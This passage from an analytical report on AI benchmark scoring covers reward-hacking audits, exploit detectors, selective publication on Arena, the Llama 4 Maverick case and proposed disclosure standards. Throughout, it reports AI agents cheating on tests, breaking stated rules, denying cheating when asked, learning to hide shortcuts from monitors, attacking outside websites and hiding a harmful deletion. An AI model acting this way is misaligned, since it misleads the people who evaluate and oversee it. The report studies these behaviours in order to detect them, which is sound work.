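When exploits count as failures (last column), Claude Opus 4.8 scores 35%, by far the lowest of the three models. After an ordinary warning it passed 20 challenges without exploits, and after the severe one it passed 14. Kouremetis and colleagues caution that two runs of the same model can differ by about four challenges by chance, but the rise from 8 to 20 is far larger. Much of the model's low score therefore came from its choice of method rather than a lack of ability.

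On average, the solve rate also rose, from 26.1% to 36.0% with the ordinary warning and to 34.4% with the severe one, presumably because models that would have looked up an answer tried the challenge instead. Counting exploits as failures therefore underestimates what a model can do. Underestimating is reasonable when advertising a model, but less so when testing whether it is dangerous.

Some of these runs arguably shouldn't be called exploits. Without a warning, the instructions didn't rule out web searches, and 161 of the 167 runs with an attempted exploit involved one. An agent that has a search tool and looks up a published solution may simply be using its tools. Such a run still doesn't measure hacking skill, which is the test's purpose, so it shouldn't count towards a capability score. But it is weak evidence that the model will break rules. The runs with the severe warning are better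 evidence of that. In those runs, 11 of 185 passes still involved an exploit, spread over eight models. In seven runs the model referred to the rule and then broke it.

The definition is also strict because Dreadnode treats a pass as exploited if the model searched for the challenge by name, even if the search turned up nothing useful and the model then solved the challenge itself. Earlier audits of the same benchmark found far less cheating. CAISI found it in about 0.3% of all records, and another team found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the gap partly to their broader definition and partly to the absence of any warning in their baseline. All of these rates can be accurate, but readers need to know the definition and denominator behind each one to interpret it.

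### A model's hack and a submitter's cheating

On a public leaderboard, the company that submits an agent may also have broken the rules. The rules for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, treat violations by the company separately from exploits by the model.

Under these rules, a model reward hacks when it completes a task by exploiting a loophole, without showing the skill the task is meant to measure. The run scores zero, but the submission stays up. A submitter cheats by altering the benchmark in its agent's favour or giving the agent information about specific tasks. The team then removes the submission immediately and decides case by case whether the company may try again.

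The incidents behind the rules show why intent is hard to judge from a score. One company had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent; the team removed it from the leaderboard, and the company later apologised publicly. A second company had uploaded the benchmark's test files along with its agent, said this was an accident, and was invited to resubmit. A third agent began each job by writing itself a file of notes, and sometimes downloaded the solution into it. The team lists this as cheating but applied the penalty for reward hacking, a zero for the affected runs, which suggests that the line between a model's behaviour and its developer's design is not always clear.

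Submitters must provide the trajectory, a step-by-step record of what the agent did, for every passing run. A model judge searches these records for exploits. Submitters can dispute its findings, and the team promised to release the judge so that submitters can check their own runs before submitting them. Releasing it would help honest companies catch mistakes, but it would also let a less honest company adjust its agent until the judge stopped flagging its runs.

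Because the requirement covers only passing runs, the leaderboard can't show how often agents try to exploit a task and fail. In Dreadnode's runs without a warning, 89 of the 167 attempts failed, so an audit of only passing runs would have missed more than half of them. This doesn't matter for ranking agents by ability, since a failed run scores zero either way. But a customer who wants to know how the agent behaves when it gets stuck needs the failed runs most of all.

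### Patching the test, then checking the runs

Evaluators can also repair the tests before running them. Such repairs cut exploits by 87.7% in Thaman's benchmark, but they rarely remove every way to exploit a test. Dreadnode's warnings had a similar limit. Under the severe warning, runs with web searches fell from 161 to 25, but runs in which the model probed the test's own files and settings rose from 15 to 20.

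A developer can therefore patch the tests and still check the finished runs. Poolside did both in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which presents two coding models and their results on four benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.0. The abstract describes the models as competitive with the best open models in their weight classes.

Patching a test and checking runs afterward both make a score more trustworthy, but they also make a claim that a model is "competitive" harder to judge. A patch changes the test, whether it closes a loophole or fixes something broken, so a score on the patched version isn't strictly comparable with a rival's score on the original. A post-hoc check lowers the score of any model that exploits tests. A developer that checks only its own runs therefore puts its model at a disadvantage, while copying rivals' scores from reports that used a different rule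 could bias the comparison in either direction. Readers need to know which tests changed, what the check found, and whether every model in the chart went through the same process.

Scoring rules can differ even within one document. Kouremetis and colleagues report that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 excludes exploited runs from its software-engineering scores but doesn't apply the same audit to its cybersecurity scores. A reader who knows about the audit could easily assume that it covers both sets of scores.

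### When the detector is wrong

Every rule except counting exploits as successes requires finding the exploits first, and any exploit the detector misses counts as a success. In the opening example, a detector that caught only 10 of the 20 exploits would raise the strict score from 30% to 40%. False alarms lower the score by turning honest passes into failures.

Detection works best when the exploit is blatant. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment that was easy to exploit, and compared three detectors with human review: a model judge, hidden tests, and a check for edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

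Long runs are harder. Dreadnode began with a model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found by reading several hundred records that it overlooked exploits buried in transcripts of more than 100 messages. The average record had about 111. The company then added three more stages:

1. A program searches every transcript for suspicious patterns and flags anything that might be an exploit.
2. The judge looks again at each action where it and the program disagree.
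3. A human reviewer settles what remains and spot-checks uncertain verdicts.

The human stage matters because an honest solution can resemble an exploit. The model must recover the flag from the vulnerable program and may not read it from the test's own files, but both can involve the same command. Kouremetis and colleagues did not measure the error rate of the full process, so the true solve rate could be somewhat above or below 26.1%.

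Evaluators cannot rely on asking a model whether it exploited the test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five models AISI caught cheating on cybersecurity tasks would not admit it when asked.

Two audits of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro show how much the definition of an exploit can change a score. In one by the software company Cursor, which Rogero cites, a model reviewed 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution. Another, which Kouremetis and colleagues cite, looked for a narrower kind of exploit and found that 18% to 25% of passes by Claude Opus models had drawn on the answer in the project's version history. If exploited passes count as failures, a model that passed 80% of the tasks would score about 30% at the first audit's rate and 60% to 66% at the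 second's.

Training can make the errors worse. Suppose that a detector catches 18 of the 20 exploits before further training, for a strict score of 32%. Training then raises the number of passes to 60, of which 30 are exploits, and makes exploits harder to spot, so the detector catches only 15. The strict score rises to 45% and the reported exploit rate falls from 18% to 15%. But the agent still does only 30 tasks properly, and its true exploit rate has risen from 20% to 30%. Google's accidental penalty, which taught a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts, shows how training might weaken a detector that relies on written reasoning. The correction for judge errors described earlier would help only if people had checked a sample of the final model's runs.

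METR similarly regards GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour as somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI noticed and reported it. METR would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible problems if there were reason to think the model had learned to avoid detection.

### A separate line for the exploit rate

Counting exploits as failures is usually the best single rule for a capability score. It gives no credit for work the agent didn't do, and it keeps the hard tasks in the sample. But it hides how prone the agent is to exploit tests, since an agent that admits defeat and an agent that breaks into the grader both get zero. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test attacked the website Hugging Face and several other targets, apparently to cheat on the test, according to Rogero. Scoring those runs as ordinary failures would measure the models' capability correctly but give readers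 no warning of the attacks.

Reports can fix this by printing the exploit rate separately, next to the score. For the agent in the opening example, the report would list 30% clean passes, 20% exploited passes, and the share of runs with a failed exploit attempt. Readers can then calculate the score under whichever rule suits their purpose.

Scoring an exploit as a failure also doesn't undo its effects on other agents when they share their work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. Most agents copied a teammate's exploit even when it was labeled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the exploit down. Agents who had seen an accepted exploit cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents who had seen an empty record.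 These set-ups made cheating easy, so the percentages won't carry over to every workplace. But the results show that exploits an evaluator has already scored as zero could still harm a company running many agents on a shared project.

An exploit rate depends partly on the test. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to exploit 65% of Dreadnode's challenges without a warning and none with a severe one, and METR believes that the wording of its own prompts and tasks affects the rates it observes. Some developers may object to reporting exploit rates on these grounds, but pass rates also depend on prompts and tasks, and nobody withholds them for that reason. Reports should therefore state what the instructions prohibited, which tools the agent had, and whether known loopholes were still open, since a rate of zero on a test with no loopholes is weak evidence of good conduct.

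The exploit rate can't replace the capability score. In Dreadnode's study, DeepSeek-R1-0528 was the only model that never attempted an exploit in runs without a warning, but it also passed none of the 23 challenges.

The AI security company Gray Swan publishes exploit rates as separate results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. The tracker's reward hacking benchmark measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker and from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

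| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order near the top is uncertain, but the gap between the top and the bottom is too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself under a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

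Its definition of cheating is broader than a benchmark's would be. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The agent met its target without fooling a test suite, but in a way its user would not have wanted.

Nobody can correct a model's pass rate on Terminal-Bench or Cybench by subtracting the tracker's cheating rate for that model, because the tasks, prompts and definitions all differ. A model that cheats in 1% of one set of runs may cheat in half of another. A developer that publishes a pass rate has to count the exploits in the runs that produced it.

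## Choosing which versions and results to publish

A developer that scores every run correctly still has to choose which version of the model to release and which results to publish. Training usually produces many candidates, such as checkpoints from different steps, runs with different reward weights, and one model under several system prompts. If the team tests them all and publishes the best score, that score will on average be too high. The top-scoring candidate will also tend to be the one that best suits the judge, so selection can add to any drift from training.

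### How luck inflates the best score

Suppose a team has 27 variants of a model that are all equally good, and a leaderboard measures each one with a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores will, by luck, be on average 2.0 standard errors above the variants' true level. If the team publishes the highest score, it can expect that figure to be about 20 points too high.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors | With a standard error of 10 points |
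|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 25 |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few variants. Testing ten adds 15 points, and testing ninety more adds only another ten.

The effect doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution. If F(x) is the chance that one variant scores below x, the chance that all N variants do is F(x) raised to the power N, which is smaller than F(x) whenever F(x) lies between 0 and 1. The best of several scores is therefore more likely than a single score to reach x.

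Twenty points would matter a lot on Arena, where the leading models' scores are close together. A standard error of 10 points is also realistic there. For evenly matched models, the standard error is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or about 10 points at 1,200 votes. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model.

The same arithmetic applies when a developer tests one model on many benchmarks. Suppose training doesn't change the model's performance, and the developer measures the change on 20 independent benchmarks, each with a standard error of one point. The five most favourable results will show an average gain of about 1.2 points, so a launch post that includes only those five will report an improvement when there was none.

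### When the variants differ in style

Real variants differ. Suppose the 27 variants are equal in substance but vary in length, formatting and warmth, and voters' preferences for these traits give the variants' true scores a standard deviation of 20 points. Adding the measurement error of 10 points raises the standard deviation of the observed scores to about 22, and the top-scoring variant will appear about 45 points above the average. About 9 of those points are luck. The other 36 are real, in the sense that voters would still prefer that variant however many votes they cast.

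Those 36 points come from style. The winner's style is typically 1.8 standard deviations closer to the voters' tastes than the average candidate's, although no training step pushed it there. Picking the best variant acts like another round of training on the voters' preferences. In practice, the variants also differ in substance, and selection rewards both style and substance. If the two vary independently and affect votes equally, half of the winner's real advantage will come from style.

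### Private testing on Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied how much of this selection happens on Arena. They combined records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Eight of the thirteen authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses this.

Companies can test unreleased models on Arena under code names. Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the code-named models who had trained them. The researchers attributed 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4, and ten to Google. Meta had 16 more on the image leaderboard.

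This method is approximate because a model's responses can name the wrong developer. The variant "kronus" named Meta in 73 responses, but seven variants called "unicorn-engine" did so in only one to four responses each. Other companies also build models on Llama. The true number could be somewhat lower than 27, or higher if the search missed some. LMArena, the organisation that ran the site, did not dispute the count in its published reply.

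The variants also differed in style. One of the questions asked for only the model's name and who had trained it. Most of Meta's variants answered in a line, such as "Llama, trained by Meta." The variant "spider" answered with a long paragraph that praised the question as "refreshingly direct" and promised "No fluff". These answers show that Meta's variants differed in traits that voters are known to reward, but they don't show which variant voters preferred.

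Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so they estimated the benefit of selection with two simulations. In the first, they gave a family of variants an average score of 1200 and published only the best. Testing 20 variants raised the published score by about 50 points. One of the paper's summary boxes still gives an older estimate of 100 points for ten variants. In the second simulation, a company whose models were weaker on average outranked a stronger rival because it could choose among several variants while the rival submitted only one.

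They also ran an experiment on the live site in March 2025, submitting the same 8-billion-parameter model twice without telling the organisers that the entries were identical. The scores were 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two identical entries with these margins of error would differ by about 12 points on average, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. They then submitted two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model that did well on different benchmarks. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. That gap is more than twice its standard error, so voters probably preferred one version to the other.

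### Unequal access to data

Private testing also gives a company more of the prompts Arena's users write. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant on the site to 19.4% with three. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Differences in how often Arena sampled each model contributed to these unequal shares. On the busiest days Singh and colleagues recorded, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with about 3% for the Allen Institute for AI's most frequently sampled model.

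Past prompts are useful because users repeat them. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% recurred word for word in January. To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with different shares of Arena data. They compared these with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts, and GPT-4o judged the responses.

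| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge fell slightly. The model may have become better at answering the kinds of questions Arena's users ask, learned the style judges like, or both. If a developer published only the first column, readers couldn't tell that the improvement was specific to one kind of test.

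### LMArena's reply

The main disagreement is over how much selection inflates scores. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and says it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the original simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width determined the result, and that Singh and colleagues chose this width arbitrarily. Their revised paper simulates battles and fits the leaderboard's statistical model to them, but it still has to assume how much the variants differ.

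The paper and LMArena nearly agree on how much luck alone raises the top score among identical variants. For 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, the paper's appendix gives 18 points, using a simple formula that overestimates the effect. The exact calculation gives 14, close to LMArena's 11. The paper's larger figures come from variants that truly differ. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest measured score among 50 variants should be about 47 points above the average, with only about 4 of those points due to luck.

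LMArena calls the remainder legitimate, because "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". LMArena is right that these points don't make the published score inaccurate, and Singh and colleagues are wrong to call the whole amount bias. But LMArena assumes that the model voters like best is the best model. If the candidates differ mainly in how chatty they are, the leaderboard will help a company find its chattiest one. The software developer Willison also criticised LMArena's first responses for not addressing this part of the paper. He argued that companies that can quietly drop dozens of variants have an incentive to game the system, and that the public could learn from the unpublished scores how well those companies build models.

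LMArena also answered five other claims.

| Claim in the paper | LMArena's reply | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Identical models can get different scores | The margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise | Both are right, since a company that keeps the higher score benefits from ordinary noise |
| Some companies get preferential treatment in private testing | Any provider may test as many variants as capacity allows, and Cohere tested nine in early 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI | Still disputed; some of Cohere's tests were part of the experiment, and Singh and colleagues found none from academic labs |
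| The testing policy was unstated | Rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024 | The rules were public, but LMArena promised to state explicitly that providers may test several variants only after the paper appeared |
| Fully open-source models received about 9% of the data | Open models had 40.9% of battles | The definitions differ; adding the paper's 29.7% for open-weight models brings its total to nearly 39% |
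| Arena data can raise performance by 112% | The experiment used Arena-Hard and a model judge, not Arena's voters | LMArena is right, and the gain in real votes is unknown |

### What had changed by 2026

LMArena kept several of its promises. In its mid-2025 *Chatbot Arena Policy*, it told all providers that they could test several variants before release, and it introduced a public list of models retired from battles. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models hardly appeared in battles any more, though only 47 were officially retired.

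In September 2025, Arena began marking a model's score as "preliminary" if the model had first been tested anonymously, until enough people had voted on it after its release. The rule applies more widely than LMArena had promised, since the original plan covered only companies that tested more than ten variants at once. But it requires only "enough" fresh votes, while the plan specified 2,000.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in place in October 2026, also covers models that Arena ranks shortly before their general release. The provider must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Even an identical model can behave differently under another system prompt. The April version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), allowed providers to choose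 a system prompt for public models, but the later version omits this permission.

Companies may still test multiple variants privately, see the results and withdraw whichever they like, which is the practice at the centre of the dispute. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a cap of perhaps three variants at a time. The policy contains neither, and it doesn't require companies to publish how many variants they tried. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* gives a total for the whole site, more than 300 pre-release tests alongside 400 public models, but readers need to know how many variants were tested for each published score.

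Access to the votes may even have narrowed. Arena promised in its mid-2025 policy to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July of that year, but in its 2026 policy it promises to share only portions of its data. Singh and colleagues still presented their main findings at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

### The Llama 4 Maverick case

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download in early April 2025. The announcement, reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*, praised the model's ratio of performance to cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the experimental version was not the one Meta had released.

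Users soon noticed that the downloadable Maverick performed differently from the experimental version on the leaderboard. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder) reports that the experimental version dropped from second to fifth place under style control.

On 8 April, LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for public review and promised to add the downloadable version to its leaderboard. It said that it was updating its policies and that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the ranked model was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). The downloadable version then entered in 32nd place. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* notes that it ranked behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

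Style control therefore corrected only a small part of the problem. A reader who checked the corrected ranking would still have expected a model in fifth place and downloaded one in 32nd. The two versions may have differed in substance, or in traits such as tone that style control doesn't correct for. Either way, correcting one model's score doesn't provide an estimate of another's.

Meta had disclosed that the ranked version was different, in several places:

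- The announcement called it an "experimental chat version" in the same sentence as the score.
- The Llama website described it as optimised for conversation, according to Tech Edition (2025).
- The leaderboard listed it as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental".

Many readers missed these descriptions. Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* first reported that Maverick was in second place, and he later added a correction admitting that he had overlooked the phrase in the announcement. Tsai's *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks* quotes The Verge's report that researchers found the disclosure in "fine print" while digging through Meta's documentation. Even a reader who noticed the phrase might not have understood that the score belonged to a model they couldn't download. The sentence "The version you can download has not yet been ranked" would have prevented the confusion.

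heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* makes an accusation in its headline that its own reporting only partly supports. It says that Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model correctly, but that Meta gave no indication that the results didn't apply to the freely available model. Meta said that it experiments with many versions, and denied having trained Llama 4 on benchmarks. The evidence shows that Meta built a model to please voters and used its score to promote a different one. It doesn't show that Meta tried to conceal the difference, because the company named it in the announcement itself.

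The case is also weaker evidence of best-of-many selection than it may seem. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants before the launch, but neither they nor the press accounts establish how Meta chose the one it ranked. Its score may be due more to deliberate tuning for conversation than to luck. Arena's later requirement for written confirmation addresses the mismatch between the ranked and released models, but it would not stop a company from testing 27 variants and releasing the one voters liked most.

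### Rules for choosing a version

A team can avoid most of these problems by writing down its selection rule before it sees any results. For example, it might release the checkpoint with the highest score on hidden tests, provided that its median answer is no more than 20% longer than the starting model's and its exploit rate is no higher. The rule should name the judge, the prompts and the benchmarks that the team will publish. If an unexpected fault forces the team to depart from the rule, it can say so in the report.

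The team should also publish how many variants it tried, counting every one whose result on the published test it saw, including those that differed only in system prompt or sampling settings. With that number and the standard error, readers can use the table at the start of this section to estimate how much luck may have added to the published score. The estimate will be too high if the variants answered the same questions, because some of the luck was shared and couldn't affect which one scored highest. Publishing the lowest and median scores too would show how much the variants' scores differed.

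Testing many variants is good engineering, though some developers may worry that a high count will look like gaming. A company that tried 27 variants and retested the winner has a more reliable score than one that tried three and didn't retest. Arena runs the private tests itself, so it could print each company's count beside its score without relying on the company to report it.

The last step is to retest the chosen variant on fresh data and publish the new result. Adding new votes to the old ones removes the inflation slowly. If the winner of 27 has 1,200 votes and a score 20 points too high, another 1,200 votes reduce the excess to 10 points, and it takes 10,800 new votes to reduce it to 2. A score based only on new votes doesn't have this excess. With 1,200 new votes, its standard error is again 10 points, and the retest needs only about a twenty-seventh as many votes as the original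 comparison. The team must publish the new score even if it is disappointing, because switching to the runner-up and testing again would restart the selection.

Retesting the chosen candidate removes the effect of luck on its score, but the style that selection favoured remains. The team can show how much selection affected style by adding a column for a typical candidate to the drift table. If the starting model averages 250 words per answer, the typical candidate 400 and the chosen one 500, training accounts for 150 of the extra words and selection for the other 100.

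## What a report should disclose and how to check it

If a report includes a few more numbers, readers can see what a correction, a lenient judge, an average, a convenient scoring rule or a lucky choice of version would otherwise hide. Existing reporting standards cover some of these numbers, but most focus on whether a test is sound and repeatable by others, and include little about how training changed the model.

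### What existing proposals ask for

In November 2026, Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposed a single norm for coding benchmarks: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would accompany every score and report:

- how people reviewed the benchmark's tasks, and which tasks they removed
- any requirements that the tests enforce but the task descriptions leave out
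- what the benchmark's makers did to limit leakage, where models see the tasks or answers during training
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

Ganhotra's main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults for models to repair. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026, because some tests rejected correct repairs, others checked for behaviour not specified in the task, and the answers had been public for years. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but in July 2026 it audited the public tasks, found about 30% of them broken and withdrew the recommendation.

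Scores on those public tasks had meanwhile climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the whole set. Outsiders can't subtract those passes, because OpenAI published its finding without labelling the individual tasks. Internal benchmarks are even harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.5 reported 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for the previous model, but disclosed nothing about what the benchmark contains, so nobody outside the company can check whether the gain is real.

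The audit trail describes the test but not the model's behavior. A developer could attach a perfect audit trail to an agent's score of 50% without mentioning that the agent had exploited the tests in another 20% of runs.

Ulurmak and Kurban come closer to covering this. Besides the details they require for exploit rates, such as the number of runs and the rule for identifying an exploit, they set out what other kinds of result need:

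- Safety tests: what counts as harmful, what the attacker could access, how many attempts the attacker had, how the judge scored partial compliance, what the safeguards cost ordinary users, and the exact model version, system prompt, settings and tools.
- Prompts: the exact template, the order of the questions, how many versions of the prompt the evaluator tried, and how it combined the results.
- Judges: a comparison with human verdicts or known answers, and checks for sensitivity to answer order and style. Agreement between model judges isn't enough.

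The number of attempts and the prompt format can both greatly change a result. If each attack has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a hundred attempts succeed at least once 63% of the time. A report of "99% resistance" is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study in which GPT-3.5's accuracy differed by up to 56 points between prompt formats, with a median spread of 6.4.

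They would divide a report into three records. The first gives the results and explains how the evaluator obtained them. The second traces each figure to an exact checkpoint or access date and marks any estimates. The third states who ran the tests, what access they had and how they handled conflicts of interest. Their own comparison of ten models shows that this is difficult. It usefully marks 13 of its 70 basic figures as estimates, but it gives only rounded values, so readers can't run some of the robustness checks they recommend.

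*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem with averages by tracing every score through up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite, a single benchmark, a subset of its questions and a scoring rule. In its example, a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced questions in a version called MATH-500, as reported by one index.

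They also applied their format to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time. Some of the missing settings may appear in documents that nobody had entered in the database, so the figures describe what readers can easily find. They still suggest that readers usually have a score from only one party, without the details needed to repeat the test.

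Official guidance is mostly voluntary and covers only part of the problem. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators check automatic graders against human judgements on a representative sample. It also recommends recording each change made to a test during the evaluation, the reason for it and its effect on the results. But it excludes tests of agents and of how models tend to behave, where exploits and sycophancy would appear.

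In the United States, NIST's voluntary draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* includes practices for reporting results. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) also drafted templates for NIST in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*. Their basic template for models requires only enough information to identify the model and makes evaluation results optional. But anyone can write a "profile" that adds fields and makes optional ones compulsory for developers who claim to follow it. An industry group could set a stricter disclosure standard by writing such a profile instead of a whole new template.

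The European Union has the nearest thing to a legal duty. As the Network notes, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to show that their tests of a model have internal validity, that the results carry over to real-world conditions, and that others can reproduce them. Developers sign the code voluntarily, as one way of showing that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that counted exploited runs as successes would struggle to show internal validity, since the score would partly measure flaws in the test. But none of the three requirements obliges a company to publish a raw win rate in a launch post.

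### What medical trials show about compliance

Medical researchers have a stronger safeguard against selective reporting. Before a trial starts, they record in a public, time-stamped registry which outcomes they plan to measure and which one is primary. If they register deaths as the primary outcome and later publish a paper that leads with blood pressure, anyone can see the switch. CONSORT, a widely endorsed reporting guideline, allows researchers to change outcomes but requires them to disclose and explain the change.

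Switching is still common. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a literature review, cites a 2009 study that found primary outcome discrepancies in 46 of 147 properly registered trials and a 2017 study that found switching in 39 of 216 cancer trials.

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested whether journals would correct the problem. They checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015, comparing each article with the trial's protocol or registry entry. CONSORT listed all five journals as endorsing its guideline.

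| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Primary outcomes reported correctly | 76% |
| Secondary outcomes reported correctly | 55% |
| New outcomes added without saying so | 5.4 per trial |
| Trials needing a correction letter | 58 of 67 (87%) |
| Letters that the journals published | 23 of 58 (40%) |

The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. Both said they lacked space for all the planned outcomes, although articles in the five journals reported an average of five unplanned ones. The *New England Journal* also argued that any interested reader could compare an article with its protocol. Goldacre and colleagues found that this comparison took one to seven hours per trial, and that only 43% of the trials had a public protocol from before the trial began.

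Trial registration made the discrepancies detectable but didn't prevent them, and a journal's endorsement of CONSORT gave little assurance that its articles followed it. AI developers could just as easily sign a disclosure standard and ignore it. A standard should therefore require disclosures in a format that a reviewer can check in minutes, and make it someone's job to check them.

The letters are also a good model for AI reviewers. Goldacre and colleagues reported the mismatch between plan and publication without commenting on the researchers' motives. They published their coding of every outcome so others could contest it, and later acknowledged two errors among 756 discrepancies.

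Registration would be weaker for AI than for clinical trials because a developer can run a benchmark privately in an afternoon, see the score and then register it as the primary outcome. A clinical trial takes much longer and involves many more people. A dated plan is still useful because it fixes the headline metric, the judge, the scoring rule for exploits and the drift measurements before the final test. It is most convincing when an outside organisation holds the test questions.

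### Eight disclosures

The standard below combines parts of these proposals with practices from earlier examples. The last column gives each item's source, or "new" if this standard adds it.

| Disclosure | What it stops a report from hiding | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw and corrected scores side by side | A trait that training increased and a correction then removed | Ganhotra, for benchmarks with a cleaner subset; new for length, style and judge corrections |
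| The correction's formula and coefficients | Doubtful assumptions, or an estimate far outside the data | LMSYS's practice for style control; new as a general requirement |
| A drift table starting from the checkpoint before reinforcement learning | Any change that the headline doesn't measure | New |
| The judge's identity, version and relation to training | A judge that shares the reward's tastes, or a change of judge between reports | Ulurmak and Kurban; new for the relation to training |
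| Component scores and weights | A loss that gains elsewhere offset | Reuel and colleagues for tracing components; Ulurmak and Kurban for justifying weights |
| The exploit rate, and the score under all three scoring rules | A rule that makes exploits disappear or rewards them | Ulurmak and Kurban for the rate; METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| The number of variants tried | Luck, and a style that selection favoured | New |
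| Sample transcripts | Detector errors, and exploits that nobody thought to count | Terminal-Bench's rule for passing runs; new for failed runs and ordinary answers |

A report should disclose the formula behind a corrected metric, because readers can't tell from the label "length-controlled" whether the developer fitted a regression or compared answers of similar length. NIST's *New Report* warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks can rest on implicit assumptions and misstate uncertainty.

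Developers should draw sample transcripts at random, because if they picked them by hand they could show only appealing conversations and leave out the exploits. The sample should include clean passes, exploited passes and failures, along with both models' answers to the same ordinary prompts.

A reviewer could give a report one point for each item it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and none otherwise. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, grades its criteria this way. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used the STREAM checklist to compare three leading developers' reports, partly to find out which criteria are hard to meet. The eight items would need a similar trial.

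### A filled-in example

Tern is an invented model that works as both a chatbot and an agent. Its figures continue the earlier drift table, and its developer's launch post leads with an index that rose from 59.5 to 61.5. The index is the equally weighted average of four scores.

| Measurement | Starting model | Released model |
|---|---|---|
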